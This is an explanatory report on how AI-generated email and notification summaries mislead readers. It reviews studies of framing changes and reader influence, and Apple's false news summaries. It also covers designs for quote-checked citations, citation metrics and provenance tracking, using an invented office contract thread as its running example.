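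Threads are probably harder to summarise than single emails. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models' summaries matched the human ones less closely as the number of emails grew. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found a similar difference in three AI systems that search for documents and write research reports. The components that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, compared with about 17% to 93% for the other components. Some of those mistakes involved citations, and planning a research report is a different job from summarising email. Even so, Google's 11% for single publicity emails would be a poor estimate for a thread like Tom's, where a summary gets the price right only if it treats Wednesday's message as a correction of Monday's.

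## What readers do with a wrong summary

A misleading summary causes harm only when someone relies on it, and the amount of harm depends on who could notice the mistake and when. The table shows five ways a summary could cause harm at Tom's company. Each is labeled "documented" if this section describes a reported case of it, or "reasoned" if it is only inferred from how people use email.

| Route | Example | Who could notice | Basis |
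|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | The summary gives Priya's old closing date, and Tom signs a day late. | Priya, once the quote has closed | Reasoned |
| Payment of the wrong sum | The summary gives the old price, and a bookkeeper pays £48,000 instead of £52,000. | Priya, when the money arrives | Reasoned |
| Commitment credited to someone who never made it | The summary reads "Lena will send Priya a new clause 7", which Lena never offered to do. | Priya or Tom, when no clause arrives | Reasoned |
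| Message left unanswered | Lena emails Tom a question, and the summary of his inbox leaves it out. | Lena, when she hears nothing | Reasoned |
| Sender judged by words they did not write | The summary reads "Lena refuses to approve the contract", and Tom stops consulting her. | Perhaps nobody, because Lena never sees the summary | Documented for news alerts, reasoned for email |

The wrong payment is probably the easiest mistake to correct. The bookkeeper may compare the sum with Priya's invoice before paying, and if not, Priya will ask for the missing £4,000. She would have less reason to write if the company had overpaid her. The company also discovers a missed deadline, but by then Priya no longer has to honour her price.

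Whether an overlooked message gets answered depends on whether the sender follows up. Lena can walk over to Tom's desk, but a customer or a job applicant may give up, and Tom would never learn that they had written. A sender whom the reader misjudges because of a summary is in the worst position, because she doesn't know there is a sentence to correct.

### Experiments with product reviews

Every route in the table requires the reader to believe the summary, or at least not to question it. Two groups of researchers have tested how much summaries influence people, but for shopping rather than email.

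The first group, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego, began by measuring how often a summary changes the tone of its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, they labelled each source text and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a framing change when the two labels differed. The rate of framing changes is the fraction of summaries with a different label from their source.

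*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI summaries change the framing of the original text. The researchers first had four models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and found a framing change in 21.86% of cases on average. On the reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models changed the framing 14.5% to 16% of the time, and Phi-3-mini did so 34.5% of the time. On the interviews, all four models fell between 21.9% and 26.2%. Adding two newer models raised the average to 26.42%, the figure in the published paper. None of the six models is close to the best available in late 2026.

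A summary can change the framing of a text without being wrong. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and looks, complains about its storage and battery, and finally decides to return it. The review counted as neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary, which also ends with the return, counted as negative, although many people would call the summary fair.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned the labels, and it agreed with customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its mistakes on reviews are unrelated to its mistakes on their summaries, the labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary changed the tone. The mistakes are probably related, since a summary resembles its source, but the true share of review summaries that change the tone could still be well below the reported one.

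Alessa and colleagues ran an experiment after a peer reviewer objected that they had never tested whether such changes affect people's decisions. Participants read either the original product reviews, which were neutral or negative, or summaries in which a model had wrongly made the tone positive. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people took part, and the products included headsets, headlamps and radios.

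People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. They would also have paid 4.5% more for it. The gap in purchases is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, but the paper and the university both incorrectly describe the summary readers as "32% more likely" to buy.

The effect is large partly because the researchers chose extreme changes. In their earlier data, only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but not how often everyday summaries do so. The researchers also compared distorted summaries with full reviews rather than with accurate summaries, so part of the effect may come from reading a short text instead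 of a long one.

The same peer reviewer pointed out that people also change the tone when they summarise, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, made that comparison for news, with 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a particular interpretation, even if its facts were right. In one pair, the human summary describes a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat on sale as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while the system's summary contains the phrase "growing scandal". Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often framed stories more than the human writers did, particularly in political news.

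Pastorino and Moosavi tested no readers, so their results can't show how framing affects readers' opinions. But the framing of an email summary could still change what a reader thinks. "Lena asked for a change to clause 7" and "Lena is holding up the contract" could both describe the same message from Lena, but Tom would think less of her after reading the second.

### When the summary comes first

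*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people read both a summary and the original text. In the study, 278 people in the United States each judged four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They imagined buying each product for a friend and rated it three times on a five-point scale, first after reading the product description, then once after the AI summary and once after a set of four customer reviews. The summary came before the reviews in half of the conditions and after them in the other half.

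The researchers reversed the judgements in Amazon's real summaries by hand, so that each product had a positive and a negative summary covering the same features. They paired these summaries with positive or negative reviews. Each participant saw two products whose summary agreed with the reviews and two whose summary contradicted them.

On average, reading the summary moved people's opinion of a product by 0.64 points in the summary's direction. By the study's estimates, the shift was about 0.9 points if people read the summary before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar effect whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people's opinions moved further towards the reviews.

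This is fairly good news for anyone who reads a wrong summary and then opens the messages. Reading an email may even correct a wrong impression more firmly than reading a review does, because reviews are matters of opinion, whereas "Please do not sign until clause 7 is amended" leaves little room for interpretation. But the participants read the reviews because the experiment put them on the screen, while Tom has to decide to scroll down to Lena's message. Outlook's phone apps put the summary below the email, which is closer to the order in which summaries had less influence.

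Negative summaries influenced people more than positive ones, especially when they came first. If the same is true of email, a summary that wrongly makes Lena sound obstructive would lower Tom's opinion of her more than a flattering one would raise it. Part of the difference may be specific to the experiment, though, because people had just read the seller's description and may already have thought well of the product.

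Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries' effect on them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. Participants could find a text more helpful without thinking it had influenced them more, and Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Still, AI summaries may influence even a reader who distrusts them.

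### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries, which condensed alerts from phone apps rather than email, are the documented case of a sender judged by words it did not write. In December 2024, according to 9to5Mac, the feature combined several BBC News alerts into one notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" and then covered Syria and South Korea. Mangione, whom police had arrested over the killing of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself.

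The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment, as Silicon UK reported in *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, then urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024).

The software developer Simon Willison noted another false alert on his blog (Willison, 2024), in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, became "Netanyahu arrested". The summary turned a step towards an arrest into an arrest, much as the summary of Tom's thread turned his conditional agreement into approval. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* lists two more. One named Luke Littler as the winner of a darts final he had not yet played, and the other falsely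 reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them, with changes, for other apps. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* describes a test version of the iPhone's software that put summaries in italics, warned of possible mistakes and let users turn summaries off from the lock screen.

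9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reported that the news summaries returned with iOS 26. In a test version, Apple asked users to turn summaries on or off separately for news and entertainment, for communication and social apps, and for everything else. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes the red warning beside the news option, which said that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". Users who read this warning still can't tell which summaries have changed a headline's meaning.

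More recent criticism concerns summaries of personal messages, which the suspension didn't cover. For *On-Device Foundational Biases*, the non-profit AI Forensics tested Apple's model on made-up scenarios. In 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third of the size, invented one only 6% of the time.

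A larger test used workplace scenarios that left it unclear whom a pronoun referred to. Apple's model picked a specific person's profession in 77% of the summaries. The same thing could easily happen in an office. If a colleague writes "Priya rang Lena, and she was annoyed about clause 7", the summary might read "Lena was annoyed about clause 7", even though the annoyed person may have been Priya.

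AI Forensics deliberately made its scenarios ambiguous, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary messages. It also accessed the model through Apple's developer tools, not the Mail app. But according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, Apple Intelligence summarises emails as well as notifications, so the results are at least a reason to test its email summaries the same way.

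The BBC could discover the false headline because anyone could compare it with the BBC's reporting. Only the recipients of Lena's email see a summary of it, so she would hear about a mistake only if one of them mentioned it. iPhone users could check a summary by tapping it to see the original alerts. They have a reason to tap when a headline is startling, but not when a closing date is wrong by two days, because it looks like any other date.

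### Using a summary to decide what to open

Summaries can still be a good guide to which emails to read. Few people read every email carefully, and without a summary they often just glance at the sender and subject line. They can then miss messages like the parking warning that Gmail's AI Inbox picked out for Snyder.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar division in shopping, citing earlier research suggesting that customers first need brief information to narrow down the choice, and read individual reviews only when they are close to buying. A summary suits the first stage. If Tom uses one only to choose which threads to open, a mistake may waste no more than a minute of his time on a thread that didn't need his attention. The mistake is more serious when a summary makes an important thread look unimportant.

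Readers can limit the risk further by checking deadlines and decisions against the messages. This works when the summary mentions the deadline or decision, even if it gets the details wrong. Suppose Tom sees "sign by 12 June" and opens the thread to confirm the date. If he reads to the end, he finds Priya's correction and also sees Lena's request not to sign.

He has to read the thread to the end. Priya's first message gives 12 June as the closing date, so if he searches for "12 June" and stops there, the check will seem to confirm the mistake.

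The habit doesn't help Tom if the summary gives him no reason to look. "Tom accepted the price of £52,000" is accurate, but it doesn't mention the closing date or Lena, so it contains no deadline or decision for him to confirm. If an inbox summary leaves out Lena's question, he doesn't know there is a message to open. A false reassurance has much the same effect, as it did on Friday, when Tom believed Lena had approved.

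Tom would be safer if he made it a rule to read the whole thread before signing a contract, paying an invoice or making a promise, even if the summary looks fine. If he had followed that rule on Friday, he would have read Lena's message. The rule also doesn't depend on him noticing that a summary has influenced him, which participants in *First Impressions* often seemed not to notice.

The rule is much less useful when the harm comes from doing nothing. Tom takes no step when he fails to answer an email or lets a quote expire, so he never reaches a point where the rule applies. For deadlines, he could put the closing date in his calendar when he reads Priya's own message, and change it when she sends a correction. For unanswered questions, he could look through the senders and subject lines of his unread mail at the end of the day. That takes a few minutes and will still miss some messages,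 but it can catch ones the summary left out.

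## Quoting the messages and linking claims to them

Tom won't read every thread to the end before relying on its summary. He could check a summary faster if each claim had a source reference. On Friday morning, a reference beside Lena's supposed approval would have led him to her request not to sign.

### What a source reference records

A mail program can store each reference as a record with six fields: the claim, the message identifier, an exact quotation, its position in the message, the author and the time. The table shows these fields for a correct summary of Tom's thread: "The price is now £52,000, open until 10 June. Tom accepts it, but Lena says not to sign until clause 7 is amended."

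| Claim | Message | Quotation | Position | Author | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price is £52,000. | m4 | "the price is £52,000" | 26–46 | Priya | Wednesday 3 June |
| The quote is open until 10 June. | m4 | "the closing date is Wednesday 10 June" | 52–89 | Priya | Wednesday 3 June |
| Tom accepts the price. | m5 | "I accept the price of £52,000" | 0–29 | Tom | Thursday 4 June |
| Lena says not to sign until clause 7 is amended. | m3 | "Please do not sign until clause 7 is amended" | 0–44 | Lena | Tuesday 2 June |

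The position is measured in characters from the start of the message's new text. The first quotation begins after the 26th character of Priya's message and ends with the 46th.

These references don't support the word "now". Message m4 shows that Priya set a price of £52,000 on Wednesday, but it can't show that she didn't change it later. To support "now", the program would have to check the later messages too.

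The model only needs to supply the claim, the message and the quotation. Ordinary code can find the quotation's position by searching the message, and copy the author and time from the headers. This is safer than letting the model write them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a paper on academic references, warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt an entry's details while processing the search results. If code fills in the author, a false claim such as "Priya asked Tom not to sign" appears next to "Lena, 2 June", and Tom can see that the names don't match.

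Models also invent references to publications that don't exist. The same paper cites tests of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in which the error rate fell from over 70% to under 50% as the models improved. Invented references are much easier to catch in email, because the program has a complete list of the messages it gave the model. If a summary of Tom's thread cites m6, which isn't on the list, the program can reject the reference immediately.

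### The quote check step by step

A **quote check** is a text comparison that confirms that the quoted words occur in the cited message. It doesn't need a language model, and it has four steps:

1. Clean up the quotation and the message, so that differences in spacing and special characters don't matter.
2. Search the cited message for the quotation.
3. Determine whether the match is in the message's new text or in a quoted earlier message.
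4. If the check fails, repair the reference or reject it.

The first step is necessary because mail programs break long lines, turn straight quotation marks into curly ones and insert special spaces that look like ordinary ones. The checking program converts these to one standard form. It should leave letters and digits alone and reject any quotation that still doesn't match exactly. "The price is £62,000" differs from Priya's words in one character out of 20, so a program that required only a 95% match would accept the wrong price. Taking "not" out of Lena's request changes only about 9% of the characters.

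The third step prevents a genuine quotation from appearing under the wrong name. Tom's first reply (m2) probably has Priya's original offer (m1) copied underneath it. If the model cites m2 for "Our price for the work is £48,000", a simple search finds the words there, and the record lists Tom as the author of Priya's offer. The program should detect that the match is in the quoted part and change the reference to m1. If the reader joined the thread late and doesn't have m1, the reference can point to the copy in Tom's reply, labeled as Tom quoting Priya.

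The program can recognise quoted lines by their indentation or ">" marks, but it has to examine each line separately. If it treats everything below the first quoted line as old text, it will discard any answers written between quoted lines.

When the check fails, the program can first search the other messages for the quotation. If it occurs in exactly one of them, the model probably mixed up the labels, and the program can correct the reference. If it occurs in none of them, the program can ask the model to try again. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* describes a method called Citation-Enhanced Generation, which regenerates unsupported claims until citations back every sentence.

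If the program keeps asking for a new quotation without changing the claim, the model may eventually return a genuine quotation that has little to do with the claim. It is safer to have the model reread the message and rewrite the claim as well.

Deleting a claim can also mislead the reader. Suppose the model reports Lena's objection correctly but gets one word of the quotation wrong, so the program deletes the claim. Tom then sees a summary without the objection. The program could instead keep the claim, mark it as unconfirmed and link to Lena's message.

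### Genuine quotations that don't support the claim

The quote check catches invented quotations, but it passes any genuine quotation, even if it doesn't support the claim it accompanies. The table shows an invented quotation, followed by genuine quotations for all four claims in the misleading summary.

| Claim | Quotation | Quote check | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena approved the quote. | m3: "I approve the quote" | Fails | Lena never wrote this. |
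| Lena approved the quote. | m3: "Please do not sign until clause 7 is amended" | Passes | Her words contradict the claim. |
| Tom approved the £48,000 quote. | m2: "Agreed" | Passes | The quotation stops before his condition. |
| Priya's price is £48,000. | m1: "Our price for the work is £48,000" | Passes | She corrected the price on Wednesday. |
| Sign by 12 June. | m1: "The quote is open until Friday 12 June" | Passes | The date is out of date, and Priya gave no instruction to sign. |

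So every claim in that summary could pass the quote check, and Tom would see a reference to a real message beside each one. The references could make the summary look more reliable than it did without them.

Tom's shortened quotation is easy to fix. If the program always extends a quotation to the end of the sentence, "Agreed" becomes "Agreed, provided legal clears clause 7." The program would have to look at the messages after m1 to catch the old price. The quotation for Lena's supposed approval is complete and current, so the reader or an entailment model (a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another) has to compare its meaning with the claim.

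Answers to questions about email can go wrong in a similar way. In *Lost in the Request*, an AI system searched a mailbox for five relevant emails, and a language model answered from them. The model was told to use only the information in the emails. The researchers examined 118 cases in which the search had found the right email but the answer was wrong. The most common problem was content that the email didn't support. In all 118 cases, a link to the right email would have led to a real and relevant source, even though the answer was wrong.

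### References written with the summary or added afterwards

A model can write each reference together with its claim, or a program can add references to a finished summary by searching the messages for the closest passages. The second method works with any summariser, even one that produces no references. But the search will usually return a passage even if the claim is false. For example, the closest passage to "Lena approved the quote" could be Priya's line about when the quote closes, which doesn't show whether Lena approved it.

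Developers can also combine the two. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested a method in which a model writes the citations and a program then matches them to the closest passages. With Qwen, one of the models, the score for citing the right passage rose from 6.18 to 24.23, but the score for citing the right document fell from 58.08 to 49.25. The scores are out of 100 and penalise both missing and wrong citations.

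A reference added afterwards can support a claim without being the source the model used. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had ChatGPT answer people's questions, searched Google for pages relevant to each finished answer, and displayed the top results as citations. These pages might support every word of an answer, but ChatGPT hadn't used them to write it.

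The same can happen when the model writes its own references. The price of £52,000 appears in both m4 and m5, so the model could take it from Tom's message and cite Priya's. A developer can investigate this by removing m4 and generating the summary again. If the new summary still gives £52,000, the model can produce the figure without m4.

This doesn't matter to Tom, because m4 supports the claim either way, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether the system will get the next thread right. A model that just picks the highest price in a thread would give Tom the correct price and could cite the correct message, but it would give the wrong price in a thread where the supplier lowers it.

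Readers may assume that a link shows what the model used. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI chatbots. One said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

### Links to a message and links to a phrase

Mail programs mostly link to whole messages, if they provide links at all. The table is based on the companies' instructions, plus one press report that differs from them.

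| Feature | Where its references lead |
|---|---|
| Outlook thread summaries on a computer | The summary may have numbered citations, which open the corresponding email. |
| Outlook thread summaries on a phone | The instructions mention no citations. |
| Gmail thread summaries | The instructions mention no citations. |
| Gmail answers to search questions | The instructions mention no citations, but 9to5Google reported citations to past threads. |
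| Gmail's AI Inbox | A link opens the related email, chat or other source. |
| Anthropic's Citations feature | Each citation gives one or more sentences and their location in the document. |

Microsoft's steps for phones are brief, so the phone apps may have citations that the instructions don't mention.

Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* explains that Gmail first finds the most relevant emails and then generates an answer from them. The answer appears above the search results, so a reader can open those emails even without citations, but has to work out which email each part of the answer came from. 9to5Google reported on the announcement in January, so the feature may have changed since, or Google's instructions may not mention the citations.

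Google describes the link in AI Inbox as a way "to get more context". It opens a related email, which may not support every detail of the item.

A link to a whole message works well for an email as short as Lena's. In a two-page email, Tom would have to find the relevant sentence himself, and he might give up or settle on the wrong one. A link to a phrase saves him the search but can draw his attention away from the words around it. If the program shows only "I accept the price of £52,000" from his last message, the reader misses the next sentence, "I am waiting for Lena." The program can avoid this by opening the full message with the phrase highlighted.

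Precise references are also harder to check automatically. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models could spot wrong citations in legal documents. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. When a citation named the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest examples in court opinions, and 51.5% to 82.7% in legal briefs. They often accepted a passage because it was about the same topic. Models that caught more of the errors also rejected more correct citations.

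### How Anthropic's feature works

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that is similar to the record in the first table. The feature is for developers who build software on Claude, so a mail program could use it, but someone reading email wouldn't see it directly.

The developer sends the documents with the request, and Anthropic's software divides them into sentences. The model can cite one sentence or several in a row. For plain text, each citation in the response includes the document's number and title, the cited text, and the positions of its first and last characters. The model outputs only a short code for the location, and the software fills in the text from the document, so quotations should always be genuine. Anthropic also says in a tutorial that the feature will not cite documents or locations outside the material the developer supplied.

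A mail program could send the new text of each message as a separate document and match the document numbers to Message-IDs. Because the feature cites whole sentences, a citation to Tom's first reply would include his condition about clause 7. The developer can also divide the text differently, for instance to separate new text from quoted history.

Anthropic lets developers put details such as the sender's name and the date in a separate field, which the model can read but not cite. A claim such as "Priya corrected the price on Wednesday" would then have a citation for the correction but none for the day. The developer could instead put the header lines in the document, or add the name and date from the headers afterwards.

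The feature doesn't guarantee that every claim has a citation. In an example where a program extracts values from a document, Anthropic tells developers to check that each value has at least one citation. If the developer asks for the answer only as JSON, a common format for structured data, the response may contain few citations or none.

### Measuring citations

Researchers usually measure citations in two ways. **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their claim. *Wyvern* (2026), which presents a system for writing reports with citations, gives the calculation for each.

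To measure recall, an evaluator checks whether each claim's citations together support it. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. A claim without any citation counts as unsupported.

Precision is a little more complicated, because some claims need two sources. A citation counts towards precision if it meets both of these conditions:

- All the citations for the claim, taken together, support it.
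- The citation supports the claim alone, or the other citations no longer support the claim without it.

The table applies these rules to an invented summary of Tom's thread with five claims and six citations.

| Claim | Citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom is waiting for Lena. | m5 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Priya raised her price from £48,000 to £52,000. | m1, m4 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
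| Tom accepts the price of £52,000. | m2, m5 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Lena approved the quote. | m3 | No | 0 of 1 |
| The quote is open until 10 June. | None | No | None |

The citations support three of the five claims, so recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4 ÷ 6, or about 67%. For the second claim, neither cited message gives both prices, so both citations are necessary. For the third, m5 alone is enough, and m2 adds nothing because Tom wrote it before Priya changed her price.

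The last claim is true but lowers recall because it has no citation for a reader to check. A false claim can also count as supported. "Priya's price is £48,000" with a citation to m1 would get full marks, because the calculation doesn't include m4. A summary that said only "Tom accepts the price of £52,000", with a citation to m5, would score 100% on both measures despite leaving out Lena's objection.

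ALCE, an early benchmark of this kind from 2023, tested citations in long answers to questions. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, even the best systems provided complete supporting citations for only about 50% of answers. That figure is too old to describe current models, and an email thread has far fewer sources for a model to confuse. The same paper mentions a later training method that raised a combined score for recall and precision by 34.1 points.

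Anthropic says its Citations feature had higher recall and precision in its own tests than prompts that ask for citations. Developers who use the feature for email would still have to measure both on threads like their own.

### Do readers open the references?

A reference helps Tom catch a mistake only if he looks at it, and studies of chatbots suggest that people usually don't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students put questions to nine AI systems and judged the accuracy of the answers. The rates at which they hovered over references and clicked them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. The students' average satisfaction ratings for the answers were generally above 4 out of 5.

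Twelve students is a small sample, but Ding and colleagues found something similar with 303 people. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. Of the 1,976 answers with citations, participants checked the citations for 193, or about 10%. Moving the mouse over a number to see a web address counted as checking, so even fewer people would probably have read the page.

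People describe themselves as more careful. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods. These results don't necessarily conflict, because someone who checks one answer in ten verifies some of the time. One interviewee admitted to skipping sources when in a rush, which is also when people are likely to rely on an email summary.

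### Do citations make people more trusting?

Ding and colleagues tested whether citations increase trust by randomly assigning participants to see no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points.

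The paper also reports that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper estimates that random citations raised trust by 0.27 points less than relevant ones, which leaves an increase of only about 0.13 points that could easily be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all of its results look more certain than they are.

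Participants who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. Checking may have made them more doubtful, or people who already had doubts may have checked more often. Participants' trust in later answers didn't fall significantly after they checked a citation, even a random one.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) tested whether people notice bad references. Participants who saw references spent more time on the first answer and clicked more, but the researchers found no evidence that they noticed when the links were invalid. If a mail program displays a wrong reference, the reader may not catch it, even when paying attention.

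In a larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw source icons under the answer, others saw indications of the chatbot's confidence, and a control group saw neither. These additions had a small effect on people's impressions of the chatbot, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. But Tom has to decide whether to sign before he knows whether the summary is correct, so even a small effect could matter to him.

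None of these studies involved email. Tom knows the people in his thread, and he can open their messages without leaving his mail program, so he may be more likely to check. But he may be less likely to check if he has used the summaries for months without noticing a mistake.

A mail program can make checking easier by displaying the quotation under the claim, so the reader doesn't have to click. Warren and colleagues' interviewees tended to prefer excerpts from the source because they made verification less work. They also preferred sources that unfolded within the answer to ones that opened in a separate panel. If "Please do not sign until clause 7 is amended" had appeared under the claim that Lena approved, Tom would probably have seen the contradiction immediately.

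Quotations take up space, and for a thread as short as Tom's they would repeat most of the messages. In longer threads, the program could show quotations only for approvals, prices and deadlines, and use links for everything else.

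## Keeping references on claims built from other claims

A summary can quote Priya for the price of £52,000, but nobody in the thread wrote that the price rose by £4,000. The £4,000 rise is a **derived claim**, which no single message states and which a person or program reaches by combining, calculating or inferring from several statements. A reference record with one quotation from one message can't hold the evidence for it.

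Programs also reuse derived claims in other text. Suppose the mail program puts the increase in Tom's thread summary, then writes a daily digest from all his thread summaries. A task list turns the line in the digest into "Ask finance for another £4,000", and on Monday his phone shows the reminder "Finance: £4,000". If each program passes on only its text, the reminder has no link to Priya's messages, however good the references in the thread summary were. Tom may not remember whether the £4,000 was an increase or a deposit.

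People who work with databases knew about this problem long before language models. *Data Provenance* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) noted that information about where data came from is "typically lost" when people copy, transcribe or transform databases.

### The rule for passing on references

When a program builds a claim from other claims, it should keep all their references and record the operation it used. The table shows how the increase got from Priya's messages to Tom's phone.

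| Label | Claim | Built from | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Priya first quoted £48,000. | m1 | Rewording |
| c2 | Priya corrected the price to £52,000. | m4 | Rewording |
| c3 | The price rose by £4,000. | c1 and c2 | Subtraction |
| c4 | Ask finance for another £4,000. | c3 | Inference |
| c5 | Finance: £4,000 | c4 | Shortening |

If Tom taps the reminder, the program can follow the chain back and show him "£52,000 − £48,000", with Priya's words under each figure. A quote check on "£4,000" would fail because that figure isn't in the thread, but the program can check the two prices against m1 and m4 and redo the subtraction.

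The record also shows a weak step. Finance needs another £4,000 only if it has already set aside £48,000, and no message mentions that. Someone who read only the reminder would have no reason to question this assumption.

### Needed together, or enough alone

The program needs a record of whether a claim depends on all of its listed messages or only one of them, and a plain list doesn't include this. The claim that the price increased needs both of Priya's prices, so it fails if either is missing. "The price is £52,000" also has two possible sources, because Tom repeats Priya's figure in m5, but either one is enough to support it.

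*Why and Where* (Buneman et al., 2001) introduced two terms for the origins of a piece of data. **Where-provenance** is the location the data was extracted from. **Why-provenance** is the source data that influenced whether it appears. In the claim "Legal says not to sign until clause 7 is amended," the where-provenance of the words is Lena's message. The why-provenance also includes the staff directory, if the program used it to find out that Lena works in legal. If the directory is out of date, the claim may be wrong even though the quotation is exact. The figure £4,000 has why-provenance but no where-provenance, since no message contains it.

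Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, worked out a notation that separates joint need from alternatives. A semiring is a set of values that can be added and multiplied by roughly the rules of school algebra, without subtraction. Each source gets a symbol. Multiplication joins sources that a claim needs together, and addition joins alternatives. For Tom's thread, this gives:

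- "The price is £52,000": m4 + m5
- "The price rose by £4,000": m1 × (m4 + m5), which equals m1 × m4 + m1 × m5
- "At least three messages state a price": m1 × m4 × m5

The symbols stand for messages, not prices. To test a claim, the program replaces each symbol with 1 if the message is available and 0 if it isn't. Suppose Tom deletes m4. The expression for the increase becomes 1 × (0 + 1) = 1, so that claim still has support. The expression for three messages becomes 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, so that claim no longer has support. A plain list would show m1, m4 and m5 for both claims, but not that only one of them needs m4.

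Green and colleagues demonstrate the same weakness with two rows in a query result. Both rows have the same two contributors, but a query could produce one row from the first contributor alone and the other row from the second alone. Someone who distrusts one contributor needs to know which row can do without it. (They call the plain list why-provenance, while *Query By Provenance* (2016) uses the term for a set of lists, one for each way of obtaining the result.)

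In slides from the same year, Green and colleagues give trust conditions and the effects of deletions as their reasons for tracking provenance. A company could apply a trust condition by accepting a price only in the supplier's own words. It would then set m5 to 0, and m1 and m4 would still support the increase.

Two alternatives aren't necessarily independent evidence. Tom took the figure in m5 from Priya's message, so if she had mistyped it, he would have repeated her mistake.

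### Absences, counts, tone and conclusions

Some claims need more than a list of sources and an operation. The table lists suggestions for what to store for each kind of claim and how to label it for the reader.

| Kind | Claim | What to store | Label for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The price rose by £4,000. | Both prices and the subtraction | "Calculated: £52,000 − £48,000" |
| Absence | Nobody has objected to the price. | The messages searched, the question, the method and the time | "No objection to the price found in this thread's 5 messages, up to 4 June" |
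| Count | Three messages state a price. | The three messages, the range searched and the rule for what counts | "Counted: 3 of 5 messages", with a link to the list |
| Judgement of tone | Priya is in a hurry. | The words behind the judgement and the model that made it | "The assistant's impression", with the words |
| Unstated conclusion | Tom can't sign yet. | The statements used, any search and the reasoning | "Inferred: Lena asked for a change to clause 7, and no later message in this thread clears it" |

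**Claims of absence** have no passage to quote. *Provenance for Regular Path Queries* (Grahne and Thomo, 2020) describes the notation above as covering queries without negation, so it doesn't cover these claims. The evidence is the search itself, so the program has to record what it searched and how. In Tom's thread, Lena objected by writing "Please do not sign". A program that searched only for the word "object" would find nothing and could report that nobody objected. The label should also mention anything the program couldn't open, such as an attachment or a confidential message.

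A new message can make a claim of absence false even if the messages behind the claim haven't changed. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system misses this kind of change. They simulated a year of one person's email, chats, calendar and other records, and had a language model derive facts from them, such as the person's important contacts. One version of the system monitored only the threads and other groups of records that the model had cited. When someone revised the underlying records, this version missed 16.9% of the facts that changed, mostly because a new record had come into range or an old one had dropped out.

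In Tom's example, watching the thread would catch Lena objecting to the price in a reply, but not in a new email to the finance director. Xu and colleagues also tried rechecking a fact whenever anything new arrived in the same source, such as the mailbox. This missed at most 0.6% of changes, but it rechecked more than 99% of the facts that hadn't changed. A mail program could use this method only for counts and for claims that something is absent.

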